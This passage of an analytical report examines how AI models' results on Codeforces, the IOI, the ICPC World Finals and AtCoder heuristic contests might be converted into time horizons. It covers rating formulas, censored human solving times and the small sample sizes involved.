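| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with maximum reasoning | 992 | Zheng and colleagues, June 2025 |
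| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google DeepMind, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3168 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3052 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3471 | DeepSeek, September 2026 |

A trend line through this table would be misleading because the same model can get very different ratings on different tests. GPT-4o was rated 808 in OpenAI's test and 592 on LiveCodeBench Pro. Zheng and colleagues mention reports of ratings above 2700 for o4-mini-high with a terminal and web search, about 600 points more than they measured without tools. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on Codeforces*, a collection of published results, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2708 in December 2025, but Google's own test two months later rated it 2512.

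Percentiles don't solve the problem, because similar ratings can correspond to different percentiles. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile of human competitors, while Zheng and colleagues list a model rated 804 as ahead of 29% of contestants. Presumably the two percentiles are based on different groups of people.

The results on the hardest problems have changed the most. In June 2025, every model that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 0% on problems rated above 3000, which more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve. Multiple attempts improved the models' overall results considerably but helped little on these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported that GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 hard problems. If those problems had a typical rating of 3200, a success rate of one third would correspond to a rating of about 3080. With only 15 problems, sampling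 error alone leaves a range from about 2850 to 3280.

GrandCode's developers, Li and colleagues, report that it did better still. It took first place in all three of its live rounds, ahead of several of the highest-rated people on the site, and was the first to finish every problem. Two of the rounds were in Division 2, which has easier problems for lower-rated contestants. The third combined both divisions, and the system finished it in an hour and 41 minutes out of two and a half hours. These results give only a lower bound on GrandCode's rating, because a contestant who beats everyone could be slightly or vastly better than the runner-up.

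### Conversion through observed solving times

If a model did solve half of the problems at its own rating, its 50% time horizon would be the time a reference solver needs for such a problem. One way to estimate this time is from how long people took in contests. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a world-class contestant typically solves a problem rated 2000 or less in about 15 minutes. With that contestant as the reference solver, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 1992, would have had a horizon of roughly 15 minutes in June 2025. A weaker reference solver would take longer, giving the model a longer horizon.

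AtCoder Problems, an unofficial companion site to AtCoder, estimates this difference for individual problems. It shows users how likely they are to solve a problem and how long they should expect to take. The probability comes from a logistic regression of success on the contestant's rating, as a reply to Misa-Misa on Codeforces explains. For the solving time, the site fits a separate line to each problem:

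ln(time) = slope × rating + intercept

The slope is normally negative because stronger contestants are faster. In *Analysis of a Simple Model of Problem Solving Times*, Jarušek and Pelánek use the same form for a tutoring website. They model the expected logarithm of the solving time as b + aθ, where θ is the person's ability, the difficulty b is the expected log time for someone of average ability, and a describes how strongly ability affects the time. To fix the scale, they set the average ability to 0 and the average of a to −1. If a problem with a = −1 takes a person of average ability 60 minutes, someone with an ability of 1 should need 22 minutes and someone with an ability of −1 should need 163.

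The tutoring site had more than 5,000 users, who had solved over 220,000 problems in logic, mathematics and introductory programming. Jarušek and Pelánek found that the logarithm of solving time did fall linearly as ability rose. Individual times varied widely around this line, with a typical prediction off by a factor of two to three if the logarithms are natural. The model therefore predicts one person's next attempt poorly, but averages over many people can still be useful.

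The model fits a line for each problem, so one can compare the times that the same reference solver would need for all of them. This is its main advantage for estimating task lengths, because the people who solve the harder problems are usually stronger.

The following example uses two invented problems, with times in minutes.

| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.0010 | −0.0015 |
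| Intercept | 4.60 | 7.69 |
| Time of a solver rated 2400 | 9 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time of a solver rated 1600 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |

The harder problem has the steeper slope because Jarušek and Pelánek found that ability tends to matter more on difficult problems. The harder problem takes 6.6 times as long as the easier one for the solver rated 2400, and about ten times as long for the solver rated 1600. If a model's horizon moved from the easier problem to the harder one in a year, it would have doubled every 4.4 months by the stronger solver's times and every 3.6 months by the weaker solver's. So in contests, the choice of reference solver probably affects the doubling time as well as the horizons.

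The 200 minutes in the example also exceed the length of most rounds. Suppose that people rated 1600 have a median time of 200 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the natural logarithm, which is close to the smallest prediction error that Jarušek and Pelánek report. In a two-hour round, about 23% of these people would finish, and their median time would be 87 minutes. A line fitted only to successful solvers would therefore give less than half the true time. Statistical methods can account for the censored times of the others, but they require data on how long each person worked on the problem before giving up, which contest standings don't show.

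Observed solving times also cannot exceed the length of the contest. If even one contestant solved a problem rated 3500 in a two-and-a-half-hour round, its observed solving time is at most two and a half hours. The highest model ratings of 2026 therefore convert to horizons of no more than a few hours when the best contestants are the reference solvers. For weaker reference solvers, the horizon has to be estimated by extending a line beyond the recorded times.

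### Conversion through success-adjusted time

The second conversion counts failures by dividing the time per attempt by the probability of success. key-moon (2020) appears to use a similar expression in a program that estimates the difficulty of AtCoder problems. (AtCoder's version of the rating formula has a 6 in place of the 10, so a rating gap means less there than on Codeforces.) For an attempt of T hours, the Codeforces formula gives:

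success-adjusted time = T × (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

At two hours per attempt, a solver rated 2800 needs four hours on average to solve a problem rated 2800. A solver rated 2000 has about one chance in 101 per attempt, so needs 202 hours on average. When the problem is rated far above the solver, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and the implied length doubles with about every 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2) of rating difference.

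o3's rating of 2727 is 1919 points above GPT-4o's 808, or almost 16 doublings. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. For a reference solver rated well below both models, the implied task length doubled every two weeks if measured to o3's announcement, or every three weeks if measured to its release. The next table repeats the calculation for other reference solvers, still with two hours per attempt.

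| Reference solver's rating | Problem rated 808 | Problem rated 2727 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 68 hours | 4.2 million hours | 15.9 | 14 to 21 days |
| 800 | 4.1 hours | 131,000 hours | 15.0 | 15 to 23 days |
| 2000 | 2.0 hours | 133 hours | 6.1 | 36 to 56 days |
| 2800 | 2.0 hours | 3.3 hours | 0.7 | 10 to 15 months |

Both ratings, both dates and the two hours are the same in every row, but the doubling time ranges from two weeks to more than a year. There is no obvious reason to prefer one solver over another. On METR's engineering tasks, counting failures makes far less difference.

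The short doubling times also don't depend on the length of each attempt. The two hours per attempt are a factor in both problems' lengths, so they cancel out when one length is divided by the other. For a low-rated reference solver, the calculation amounts to dividing the difference in ratings by 120 and treating the result as the number of doublings in task length. Any steady rise in ratings then becomes exponential growth in task length, whether or not the newer problems take people longer.

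The lengths are also implausible. The calculation implies that a person rated 800 would need 131,000 hours to solve a problem rated 2727, which is 15 years of continuous two-hour attempts. It assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, about 1 in 66,000. Nobody can check a probability that small against the results of ordinary rounds, and someone who doesn't know the necessary technique will fail every time until they learn it, which would probably take months of study at most. The calculation also gives the strongest solver two hours for the problem rated 808, which such a person would finish in minutes.

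The conversion also magnifies differences between a model's ratings on different tests. The two published ratings of Gemini 3 Pro are 196 points apart, which would make its horizon three times as long on one test as on the other. For o4-mini-high, the gap of about 600 points would make the horizon more than 30 times as long.

If a model follows the rating formula, its odds of success halve with every 120 points, and so with every doubling of the implied length. This gives a slope β of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for any set of problems that obeys the formula. Because the formula fixes this value, its closeness to the 0.6 that METR finds on average for engineering tasks is little evidence for the method. Estimates of actual working time give a steeper slope of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, which corresponds to roughly 240 rating points per doubling, twice as many as the formula for success-adjusted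 time implies.

The ratings from 2026 would mean that the fast growth suddenly stopped. The implied task length doubles six times in the 14 months between o3 (rated 2727) and Gemini 3 Deep Think (rated 3455), or about once every ten weeks. Over the following seven months, the highest rating rises by only 16 points, which is an eighth of a doubling. The tests differ, so neither rate is reliable, but a slowdown like this is likely on any such scale. Codeforces problem ratings stop at 3500, and a model that already solves most of the hardest problems has little room left to show improvement.

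Observed solving times are the better basis for a conversion because they are based on time people spent working. The conversion still requires specifying a reference solver and making an assumption about everyone who didn't finish. Without those choices, a problem's Codeforces rating shows only how difficult it is for some people compared with others, and a model's rating of 2700 doesn't correspond to any particular time horizon.

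## Task lengths inferred from the informatics olympiad and the ICPC finals

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the ICPC World Finals have a fixed length and a fixed number of problems, so dividing the length by the number of problems gives an average time per problem. The ICPC also publishes the minute at which each team solved each problem. These times are closer to the timing data that Codeforces ratings lack. AI systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have reached gold-medal scores at one or both contests.

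### The 2025 results and the conditions behind them

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 of 600 points at IOI 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, only five of the 330 human contestants did better, and the system had the same limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI combined several general-purpose models, none trained for the olympiad, with a light scaffold that chose which answers to submit. A year earlier, a heavily fine-tuned OpenAI system had narrowly missed a bronze medal and placed in the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

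The olympiad's organisers could not vouch for most of the AI entrants. The IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that one company took part on site under supervision, while four competed from elsewhere, where the organisers could not guarantee the extent of human intervention. The minutes don't name the companies. OpenAI competed online, so it was presumably one of the four. (It was also one of the IOI's new sponsors that year.)

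At the ICPC finals in Baku in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. According to Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 answered 11 correctly. An experimental reasoning model solved the last one and chose which solutions to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access.

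According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI says its system competed under the same conditions as the students, with five hours and the problems as a PDF, and an official judge evaluated the submissions. But a comment under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings quotes a description of OpenAI's team as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The comment doesn't explain which restrictions OpenAI avoided.

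An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, write that it competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the human teams. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Several agents each proposed solutions, ran them in terminals and used all the attempts to improve them. The ICPC confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them. Neither company's statement gives the computing power used.

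### From contest minutes to a horizon

An IOI contestant has five hours for three problems, an average of 100 minutes each. Estimating a 50% time horizon from this also requires knowing how many problems the model completed, which at the IOI depends on what counts as completion. According to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, OpenAI's system got full marks on three of the six problems and scored 93, 75.29 and 65 on the other three.

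If a task requires full marks, it completed three of six. That is a 50% success rate on 100-minute tasks, so the horizon is 100 minutes. If the pass mark is 90, it completed four of six, and the log-odds of success are ln 2, or 0.69. With the slope of 1.4 estimated from LiveCodeBench, the horizon is then half a doubling above 100 minutes, or about 141 minutes. The next table also gives the result for the slope of 0.6 that METR finds on engineering tasks.

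| Pass mark | Problems completed | Horizon with slope 1.4 | Horizon with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 3 of 6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 90 points | 4 of 6 | 2 hours 21 minutes | 3 hours 43 minutes |
| 75 points | 5 of 6 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 10 hours 42 minutes |
| 60 points | 6 of 6 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

METR's own pass marks represent human performance, but that is hard to define at the IOI because the contestants differ so much. According to the IOI's *Statistics*, 165 of the 330 contestants won medals in 2025, so the bronze threshold of 252 points was roughly the median score. A gold medal required 438.30 points.

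These scores also show that 100 minutes per problem is too short for most contestants. In ten hours, the median contestant earned the equivalent of about two and a half problems, or one every 238 minutes. Hengxi Liu, who won with 591.23 points, averaged 101 minutes per problem. If the median contestant is the reference solver, every horizon in the table should be at least 2.4 times as long. The true factor is probably larger, because partial credit for the easier subtasks takes less time to earn than the remaining points.

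An ICPC team has 15 person-hours for 12 problems, or 75 person-minutes per problem. Gemini solved ten and failed two, so its odds of success were 5 to 1. Those odds imply a time horizon of 2 hours 46 minutes with the steeper slope and 8 hours with the gentler one. OpenAI solved all 12, so its results don't give a finite horizon.

Dividing by 12 again assumes that a team solves every problem, but no team did. The average team solved 6.4 problems, so it spent 141 person-minutes per solved problem.

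### Solving times on the ICPC scoreboard

The final scoreboard published by ICPC (2025) gives times for individual problems that can replace the average, but it doesn't show when a team began each one. St. Petersburg State University, the winner, solved problem L 19 minutes into the contest and problem F one minute later. One minute is too short to read, solve and code a problem, so members of the team must have been working on both at once. The recorded time is an upper limit on how long any one member worked on a problem, and it can be far above the real time for problems that a team left until late.

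The fourth column of the following table uses the same reference solvers, the 12 highest-ranked teams, for every problem. A team that didn't solve a problem counts as needing more than 300 minutes. The last column gives the success-adjusted time, assuming that each of the 139 teams spent 75 person-minutes on each problem.

| Problem | Teams that solved it | Minute of first solution | Median minute, top 12 teams | Success-adjusted time |
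|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 138 | 6 | 17 | 1.3 hours |
| D | 138 | 14 | 34 | 1.3 hours |
| F | 135 | 17 | 43 | 1.3 hours |
| I | 135 | 23 | 60 | 1.3 hours |
| J | 128 | 35 | 85 | 1.4 hours |
| K | 72 | 69 | 147 | 2.4 hours |
| H | 66 | 71 | 159 | 2.6 hours |
| A | 45 | 73 | 205 | 3.9 hours |
| E | 20 | 113 | 238 | 8.7 hours |
| B | 8 | 53 | Over 300 | 22 hours |
| G | 2 | 270 | Over 300 | 87 hours |
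| C | 0 | None | Over 300 | No estimate |

Few of these problems took close to the average of 75 person-minutes. The top 12 teams had typically solved the five easiest by minute 86, which is at most 52 person-minutes per problem, since they may have spent some of that time on other problems. Most of these teams finished with nine problems solved, so they solved four more in the remaining 214 minutes, at about 160 person-minutes each, including time spent on problems they never solved.

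The order of problems by length also differs between the columns. St. Petersburg State University solved B after 53 minutes, before any team had solved K, H, A or E, so B is a shorter task than K by the fastest solver's time. But 72 teams solved K and only eight solved B, so B is nine times as long as K by success-adjusted time. Part of the difference may arise because teams can see what others have solved and tend to work on those problems. If so, the assumption that every team spent the same time on B and K is wrong, and the scoreboard doesn't contain the data needed to correct it.

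Censored solving times would matter less for weak models, because their successes and failures would fall among the easier problems, where the human times are reasonably informative. GPT-5 failed only on what OpenAI called the hardest problem, so its horizon on this set would depend on the task lengths of the few hardest problems, for which nearly every team's solving time is censored.

### Problem C and the limits of censored times

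No team solved problem C, so its human solving time is censored for all 139 of them. The scoreboard shows only that C takes longer than the time teams spent on it. Four teams submitted a solution to C, once each, and two of those four solved nine and ten other problems. St. Petersburg State University solved its eleventh problem two minutes before the end. These teams could well have spent less than an hour on C. It would follow that C takes a strong team more than five hours, or more than 15 person-hours, only if a team had worked on it from start to finish.

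Success-adjusted time has the same weakness. If none of 139 teams solves a problem, the success rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At 75 person-minutes per team, the success-adjusted time of C is then at least 59 hours. The lower bound would be about eight hours if teams spent an average of ten person-minutes on C, and about 700 hours if they spent the whole final on it. These are lower bounds, not estimates of how long C takes, and the eight-hour bound is shorter than the 22 hours for B, which eight teams solved.

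Gemini solved Problem C within the first half hour. Lin and Cheng describe the problem as opening and closing a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many configurations. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, which let it compute the best configuration for any set of values. It then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to turn the task into a search for the values that constrain the flow most. The search space is bowl-shaped, so a program can find its lowest point by repeatedly narrowing the range.

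Gemini missed two problems, each of which at least one university team solved. It solved the problem that would have the longest human time under any conversion but failed on these two, which would have shorter times. One such reversal is compatible with an S-shaped curve, which gives only probabilities of success. The reversal also fits METR's suspicion that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than taking longer.

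### Medals, ranks and repeated attempts

A medal depends on how the other contestants did as well as on how often a system succeeds. At the ICPC finals, Tsinghua University and Arizona State University both solved nine problems, but Tsinghua placed fourth and won gold, while Arizona State placed 17th and won no medal. They differed only in time and penalties. At the IOI, the gold threshold fell from 73% of the points in 2025 to 60% in 2026.

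Medals also reward systems that succeed once in many attempts, while METR counts each of a model's independent runs separately. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, a small model specialised for contests, on the 2025 problems after the event. When the model wrote one program per problem, it averaged 291 points at the IOI, enough for bronze but not silver. When it could write up to 200 programs in each of five rounds, submit ten per round, and use the scores to improve the next round, its average rose to 468, enough for gold.

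On the ICPC problems, a single program from the same model was correct 51% of the time. With repeated submissions, the model solved an average of 9.4 of the 12 problems, while the fourth-placed team solved nine. At 75 person-minutes per problem and a slope of 1.4, the horizon is about 77 minutes for single programs and about 142 minutes with repeated submissions. The single-program figure is closer to what METR measures, although METR's models can run and correct their code before they finish. Judged on single programs, a system at gold-medal level could have a horizon of little more than an hour.

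OpenAI's first submission was right on 11 of 12 problems, far better than 51%. But this result is harder to interpret, because the experimental model chose each submission from a pool of solutions, and OpenAI hasn't said how large the pool was or how many of the rejected solutions were wrong.

### How much one contest can establish

Twelve problems are also a very small sample. Gemini solved ten of the 12 at the ICPC finals, a success rate of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 98%.

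If every problem takes 75 person-minutes and the slope is 1.4, the interval for the horizon runs from 77 minutes to 8.4 hours. With a slope of 0.6, it runs from 81 minutes to 107 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5, which is based on 228 tasks, is only about four times the lower end.

Even these intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. They assume that the problems are equally long, that Gemini's results on them are independent, and that the 75-minute figure is exact, although the scoreboard shows that it is rough.

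Results from the IOI vary in the same way. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scores 100% on the six problems of IOI 2026 but averages about 81% on those of the two previous years. Judged on 2026 alone, it would seem as good as the models at the top of the table.

### The 2026 results

There is no ICPC result for AI systems for 2026 yet because the finals have not been held. *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* (Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy, 2026) announced them for 2026, but the ICPC website now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

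In August, 386 contestants from 97 countries competed at the IOI in Tashkent (Raxmatullayeva, *From code to reasoning*, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China had the highest human score, 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). Ficek and colleagues ran a larger NVIDIA system, specialised for the contest, during the competition and before the problems were public, and it scored 535.4. They believe that no AI system had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

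The system had the same five hours a day as the contestants, no internet access, and 50 submissions per problem. It could use up to 760 GPUs at once and write up to 1,800 programs per problem. Ficek and colleagues call this a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources, and they describe the run as unofficial because the IOI did not supervise it. They later ran a more general version of their method five times on the same problems, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so chance alone could have put a system like this slightly below Xu.

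NVIDIA's 535.4 points in 2026 are almost the same share of the total as OpenAI's 533.29 in 2025, so a conversion based on 100 minutes per problem would give the two systems nearly the same horizon. But OpenAI's score was only enough for sixth place in 2025, while the best human in 2026 scored 93 points less than the 2025 winner. The 2026 problems evidently took people longer, which a conversion based on the length of the contest day doesn't capture.

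Vals AI tests models on all 18 problems from IOI 2024 to 2026. Each model works in a coding agent, where it can write, compile and test programs, but unlike contestants, models see no submission scores until they have finished. In the table of 12 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score 100%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 96.89% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 95.06%. A perfect score no longer takes hundreds of GPUs, since GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost an average of $6.50 per problem.

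The rest of the table gives further reason for caution about Codeforces ratings. DeepSeek reports a rating of 3471 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the model scores only 40.28%. A version of the larger V4 Pro (51.61%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (51.83%) both score higher, despite lower ratings. The test settings differ, and a model that relies on the judge's feedback would do worse in Vals AI's setting. Still, these models seem to do worse on olympiad problems than ratings above 3000 would suggest.

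Vals AI includes problems from several years to check whether models have seen the older ones in training. The models' average score falls from 60.78% on the 2024 problems to 56.39% on the 2025 problems and 52.88% on the 2026 problems. Prior exposure may explain some of this decline, but people also found the 2026 problems harder than the 2025 ones, so the decline is weak evidence of exposure.

A perfect score doesn't give a finite time horizon, because without failures there is no way to estimate where success begins to fall off. Suppose all 18 problems take 100 minutes and the slope is 1.4. A model with a horizon of 10 hours would solve all of them 62% of the time. With a horizon of 100 hours, the probability rises to 99.5%, and with 1,000 hours it is even closer to 100%. A maximum-likelihood fit would therefore increase the horizon without limit. The data are not enough to distinguish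 a horizon of 100 hours from one of 1,000, or to rank GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

The olympiad results give only a lower bound on the time horizon. Solving 18 of 18 problems implies a success rate of at least 81%, by the same method used for the Gemini interval. At 100 minutes per problem, that means a horizon of at least 3.5 hours with a slope of 1.4, or nine hours with a slope of 0.6. If only the six problems from 2026 count, because the models could have seen the others, the lower bound drops to between 1 hour 48 minutes and two hours. OpenAI's 2025 system had a horizon of 1 hour 40 minutes when only full marks counted. The horizon of the best models may have grown far beyond that in the following year, but the olympiad results are also compatible with hardly any growth, so they can't be used to estimate a doubling time.

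## Task lengths inferred from the AtCoder finals and other day-long contests

The olympiad and the ICPC divide five hours among several problems. A heuristic contest gives people four hours to two weeks for one problem, making it the contest format closest in duration to the longest tasks in METR's suite. An OpenAI system came second in a ten-hour heuristic final in July 2025, when METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's o3 was about two hours. That placing would imply a ten-hour horizon only if people needed ten hours to match the system's result and the system couldn't have reached it through many much shorter attempts.

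### How a heuristic contest works

In AHC006, a four-hour AtCoder contest from 2021, a program receives 1,000 delivery orders on a map. It must choose 50 of them and plan a route that picks up each order before delivering it. Shorter routes score better. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10^200, so no program can check them all within the two-second time limit.

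A contestant might begin by choosing orders that lie close together and always driving to the nearest stop. That takes minutes to write and gives a valid but mediocre route. The next version might use simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to the route and keeps those that shorten it, plus some that lengthen it so the search doesn't get stuck. After that the contestant tries faster code, better kinds of random change and sometimes a different approach.

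Contestants get a score for every version of their program almost at once. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from these contests, explains that AtCoder gives contestants a generator for test inputs and a tool that draws their solutions, so they can measure each change on their own machines. When they submit a program, AtCoder runs it on 50 to 300 hidden inputs and reports the score. In the finals, AtCoder then ranks contestants by running their last submissions on new inputs.

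### The finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists one problem, a ten-hour time limit, and a wait of at least five minutes between submissions. OpenAI's model ran on its own throughout. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it lost an early lead, caught up, and fell behind again at the last moment. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won by about 9.5%, with 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion (Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) has the exact scores). The other 11 human finalists finished behind the model. OpenAI sponsored the event, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted.

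In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the heuristic final took two days and the algorithm final took seven hours on the following day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), the page for the public version of the algorithm contest, lists the same length, 420 minutes. The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours.

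The working time of the 2026 heuristic finalists is less clear. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) rules out submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, but contestants could sleep, think or test programs during those ten hours.

| Final | Time allowed | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, 2025 | 10 hours, one problem | 1.65 trillion points, second place | 1.81 trillion points |
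| Heuristic, 2026 | Two days, one problem | Close to the maximum of 50 billion points | About a seventh of the system's score |
| Algorithm, 2026 | 7 hours, five problems | 8,300 points, all five problems | 4,300 points, three problems |

The 2026 heuristic problem was about stage lighting. According to *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*, a report by An Hye-min (안혜민) for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 given levels of brightness. They could change the components at most 200 times, far too few to rebuild the layout for each level, so they needed a design that could produce many levels with small changes. The organisers meant the problem to favour people, and one contestant briefly overtook the system on the second day.

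In the algorithm final, the system solved problems A, B and C quickly but needed about three hours for D. E took it almost six hours and five wrong submissions, according to An Hye-min. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power, and said it had no internet access. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that they couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

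### What lengths the finals imply

A perfect score in the algorithm final sets no upper limit on the horizon, for the same reason as at the olympiad, and only a weak lower limit. Five successes in five attempts imply a success rate of at least 48%, by the method used for the olympiad results. Seven hours for five problems is 84 minutes each, so the horizon is at least about 80 minutes. Using the best human's time of 140 minutes per solved problem instead raises the lower limit to a little over two hours.

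The three hours the system spent on D don't count toward its horizon. The system solved C much faster than D, but no finalist solved C, and at least one solved D, since the best human's 4,300 points can only come from A, B and D. The problem setters gave C 1,500 points and D 2,500, so they presumably expected people to find C easier too. The finalists may have spent their time on D instead of C. As at the ICPC, the results don't show how long anyone worked on a problem they didn't solve.

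The 2025 heuristic final gives a more useful estimate because one person matched the model's score. If the task is to reach 1.65 trillion points, Dębiak completed it in somewhat less than ten hours. He overtook the model only near the end, so he probably needed most of that time. The other finalists would have needed more than ten hours, but nobody knows how much more. The task length therefore depends on whether the reference is the strongest solver or the median finalist. The model's score also comes from a single run, and a 50% horizon requires knowing how often the model would do as well.

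No finalist came close to the system in 2026. Dębiak, who wasn't among that year's finalists, told Understanding AI that he would guess people need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If the finalists worked 20 hours and "a few more days" means three to five ten-hour days, the task length would be 50 to 70 hours. Other values for both assumptions are just as defensible, and Dębiak's guess has no upper limit.

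 The sevenfold gap in points doesn't help either, because points depend on the scoring formula and not on hours of work.

### From a score to a horizon

METR converts tasks with continuous scores into pass-or-fail tasks by setting a passing score. Any score in a heuristic contest can serve as the passing score, and the task length is the time people take to reach it.

Let S(t) be the best score that the median reference solver has reached after t hours of work. The task of scoring at least s then has length T(s), the time at which S(t) reaches s. If the model runs many times on the same problem and its median final score is s*, it reaches s* in half of its runs. Its 50% time horizon on that problem is:

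h = T(s*)

As an invented example, suppose that the median finalist's score after t hours is S(t) = 20 + 20 log₂ t. The finalist has 40 points after two hours, 60 after four, 80 after eight, and about 86 when the contest ends at ten hours. The table gives the horizon for three models, first assuming that people would keep gaining 20 points per doubling of time after the tenth hour, and then assuming that they would gain only 10 per doubling.

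| Model's median score | Horizon if gains continue | Horizon if gains halve after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5.7 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 100 | 16 hours | 26 hours |
| 120 | 32 hours | 102 hours |

The first model's horizon comes directly from the human data, while the third model's depends mostly on what people would have done if the contest had continued.

Some of the necessary data exist. AtCoder keeps contestants' submissions, and Imajuku and colleagues plot how human scores rise during a contest. For the 2025 final, such a curve would cover most of the range up to the model's score, but it would be based on only 12 people and one run of the model. In 2026 the best human score was about a seventh of the system's, so the curve would have to be extrapolated far beyond the data.

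Longer contests don't easily fill the gap. AHC008 lasted 343 hours, but contestants also slept and went to work, and their submissions don't show how many hours they spent on the problem. Imajuku and colleagues note that participants often beat the best contest score by continuing to improve their programs after the contest. But by then they can also study other people's solutions. To produce a usable curve for 2026, several finalists would have to keep working for a week or more without seeing the system's program, while someone recorded their working hours.

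### Results on ALE-Bench and in live contests

ALE-Bench allows repeated runs on past contests. Sakana AI developed it with AtCoder from 40 problems, ten of which form a "Lite" set. The benchmark converts a program's rank among the original contestants into a performance rating, usually between 0 and 3500. The human average is 1260.

In the 2025 tests, o4-mini-high spent four hours improving one program after another and averaged 1520 on the full set, at about $7 per problem, and 1411 on the Lite set. ALE-Agent, Sakana AI's own system, used Gemini 2.5 Pro with advice on standard techniques and a search that developed many programs in parallel. It averaged 1879 on the Lite set, at about $100 per problem. That score would place it in the top 6.8% of contestants.

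Several later systems have used the same ten problems. *The FM Agent* (2025) and *KAPSO* (2026) report modest gains over ALE-Agent. *KAPSO* also reports a slightly lower cost, about $91 per problem. *EvoX* (2026) and *Organon* (2026) start from ALE-Agent's finished programs and search for improvements.

| System | Published | Average performance on the Lite set |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Agent | June 2025 | 1879 |
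| *The FM Agent* | October 2025 | 1976 |
| *KAPSO* | January 2026 | 1909 |
| *EvoX* | February 2026 | 1958 |
| *Organon* | October 2026 | 2479 |

The differences among the first four are too small to rank them. Organon's developers ran EvoX themselves and got an average about 100 points higher than EvoX's developers had reported, a difference as large as the gap between ALE-Agent and the FM Agent. Organon's lead is much larger, but it varies by problem. Its performance was 2943 on AHC016, a problem about recognising graphs from noisy copies, but only 1323, close to the human average, on the 343-hour AHC008.

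Performance depends on rank, so it is hard to convert into hours for the same reason a Codeforces rating is. The time limits also differ, because ALE-Agent had four hours for every problem, including those that people had one or two weeks to solve. Its average performance was 2285 on the short contests and 1474 on the long ones, and part of that drop must come from its human rivals having much more time.

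ALE-Agent has also competed live, with AtCoder's permission. It finished 21st of more than 1,000 entrants in AHC047 in May 2025. In December it beat 804 people to win AHC058, a four-hour contest about planning the production of machines that build other machines. Sakana AI says the total cost was about $1,300, including 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

AHC058 allows a rough version of the score-to-time conversion. ALE-Agent took first place with its first submission, two hours into the contest. A contestant called yosupo, who finished second, then overtook it, but ALE-Agent regained the lead after about two and a half hours and won. Yosupo therefore needed at most about two and a half hours to beat ALE-Agent's first score, while no other contestant, yosupo included, matched its final score within the four hours. But this win was ALE-Agent's best result. Its rating across all its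 contests was 2592, which corresponds to 66th place among active users.

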